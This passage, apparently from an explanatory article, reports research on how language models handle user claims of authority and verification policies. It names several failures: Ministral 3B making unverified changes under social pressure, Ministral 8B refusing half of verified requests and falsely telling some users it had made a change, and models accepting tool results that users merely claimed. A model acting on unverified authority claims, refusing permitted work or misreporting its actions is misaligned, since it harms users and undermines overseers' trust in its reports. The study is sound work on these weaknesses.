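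The comparison tests more than verification, because following an explicit policy is a different task from answering an exam question. For most models, the researchers kept only scenarios that the model handled correctly without pressure, and all the scenarios were versions of the same request. Smaller models were also less reliable. Ministral 3B made the change in 36% of the unverified conversations where the user claimed authority. A program that blocks the tool until the code is valid would prevent this. But it would not stop Ministral 8B from refusing half of the verified requests, or from falsely telling users in another 20% that it had made the change.

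Verification takes time and money to build, and it turns away genuine users who have lost their codes. Many claims can't be checked against a code or database, including most arguments about what a contract means or which diagnosis fits. Where a check exists, its result has to reach the model through a channel that users can't imitate. Shapira and colleagues found that an answer presented as the official output of a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and that most models were nearly as likely to accept it when a user merely claimed the tool had returned it.
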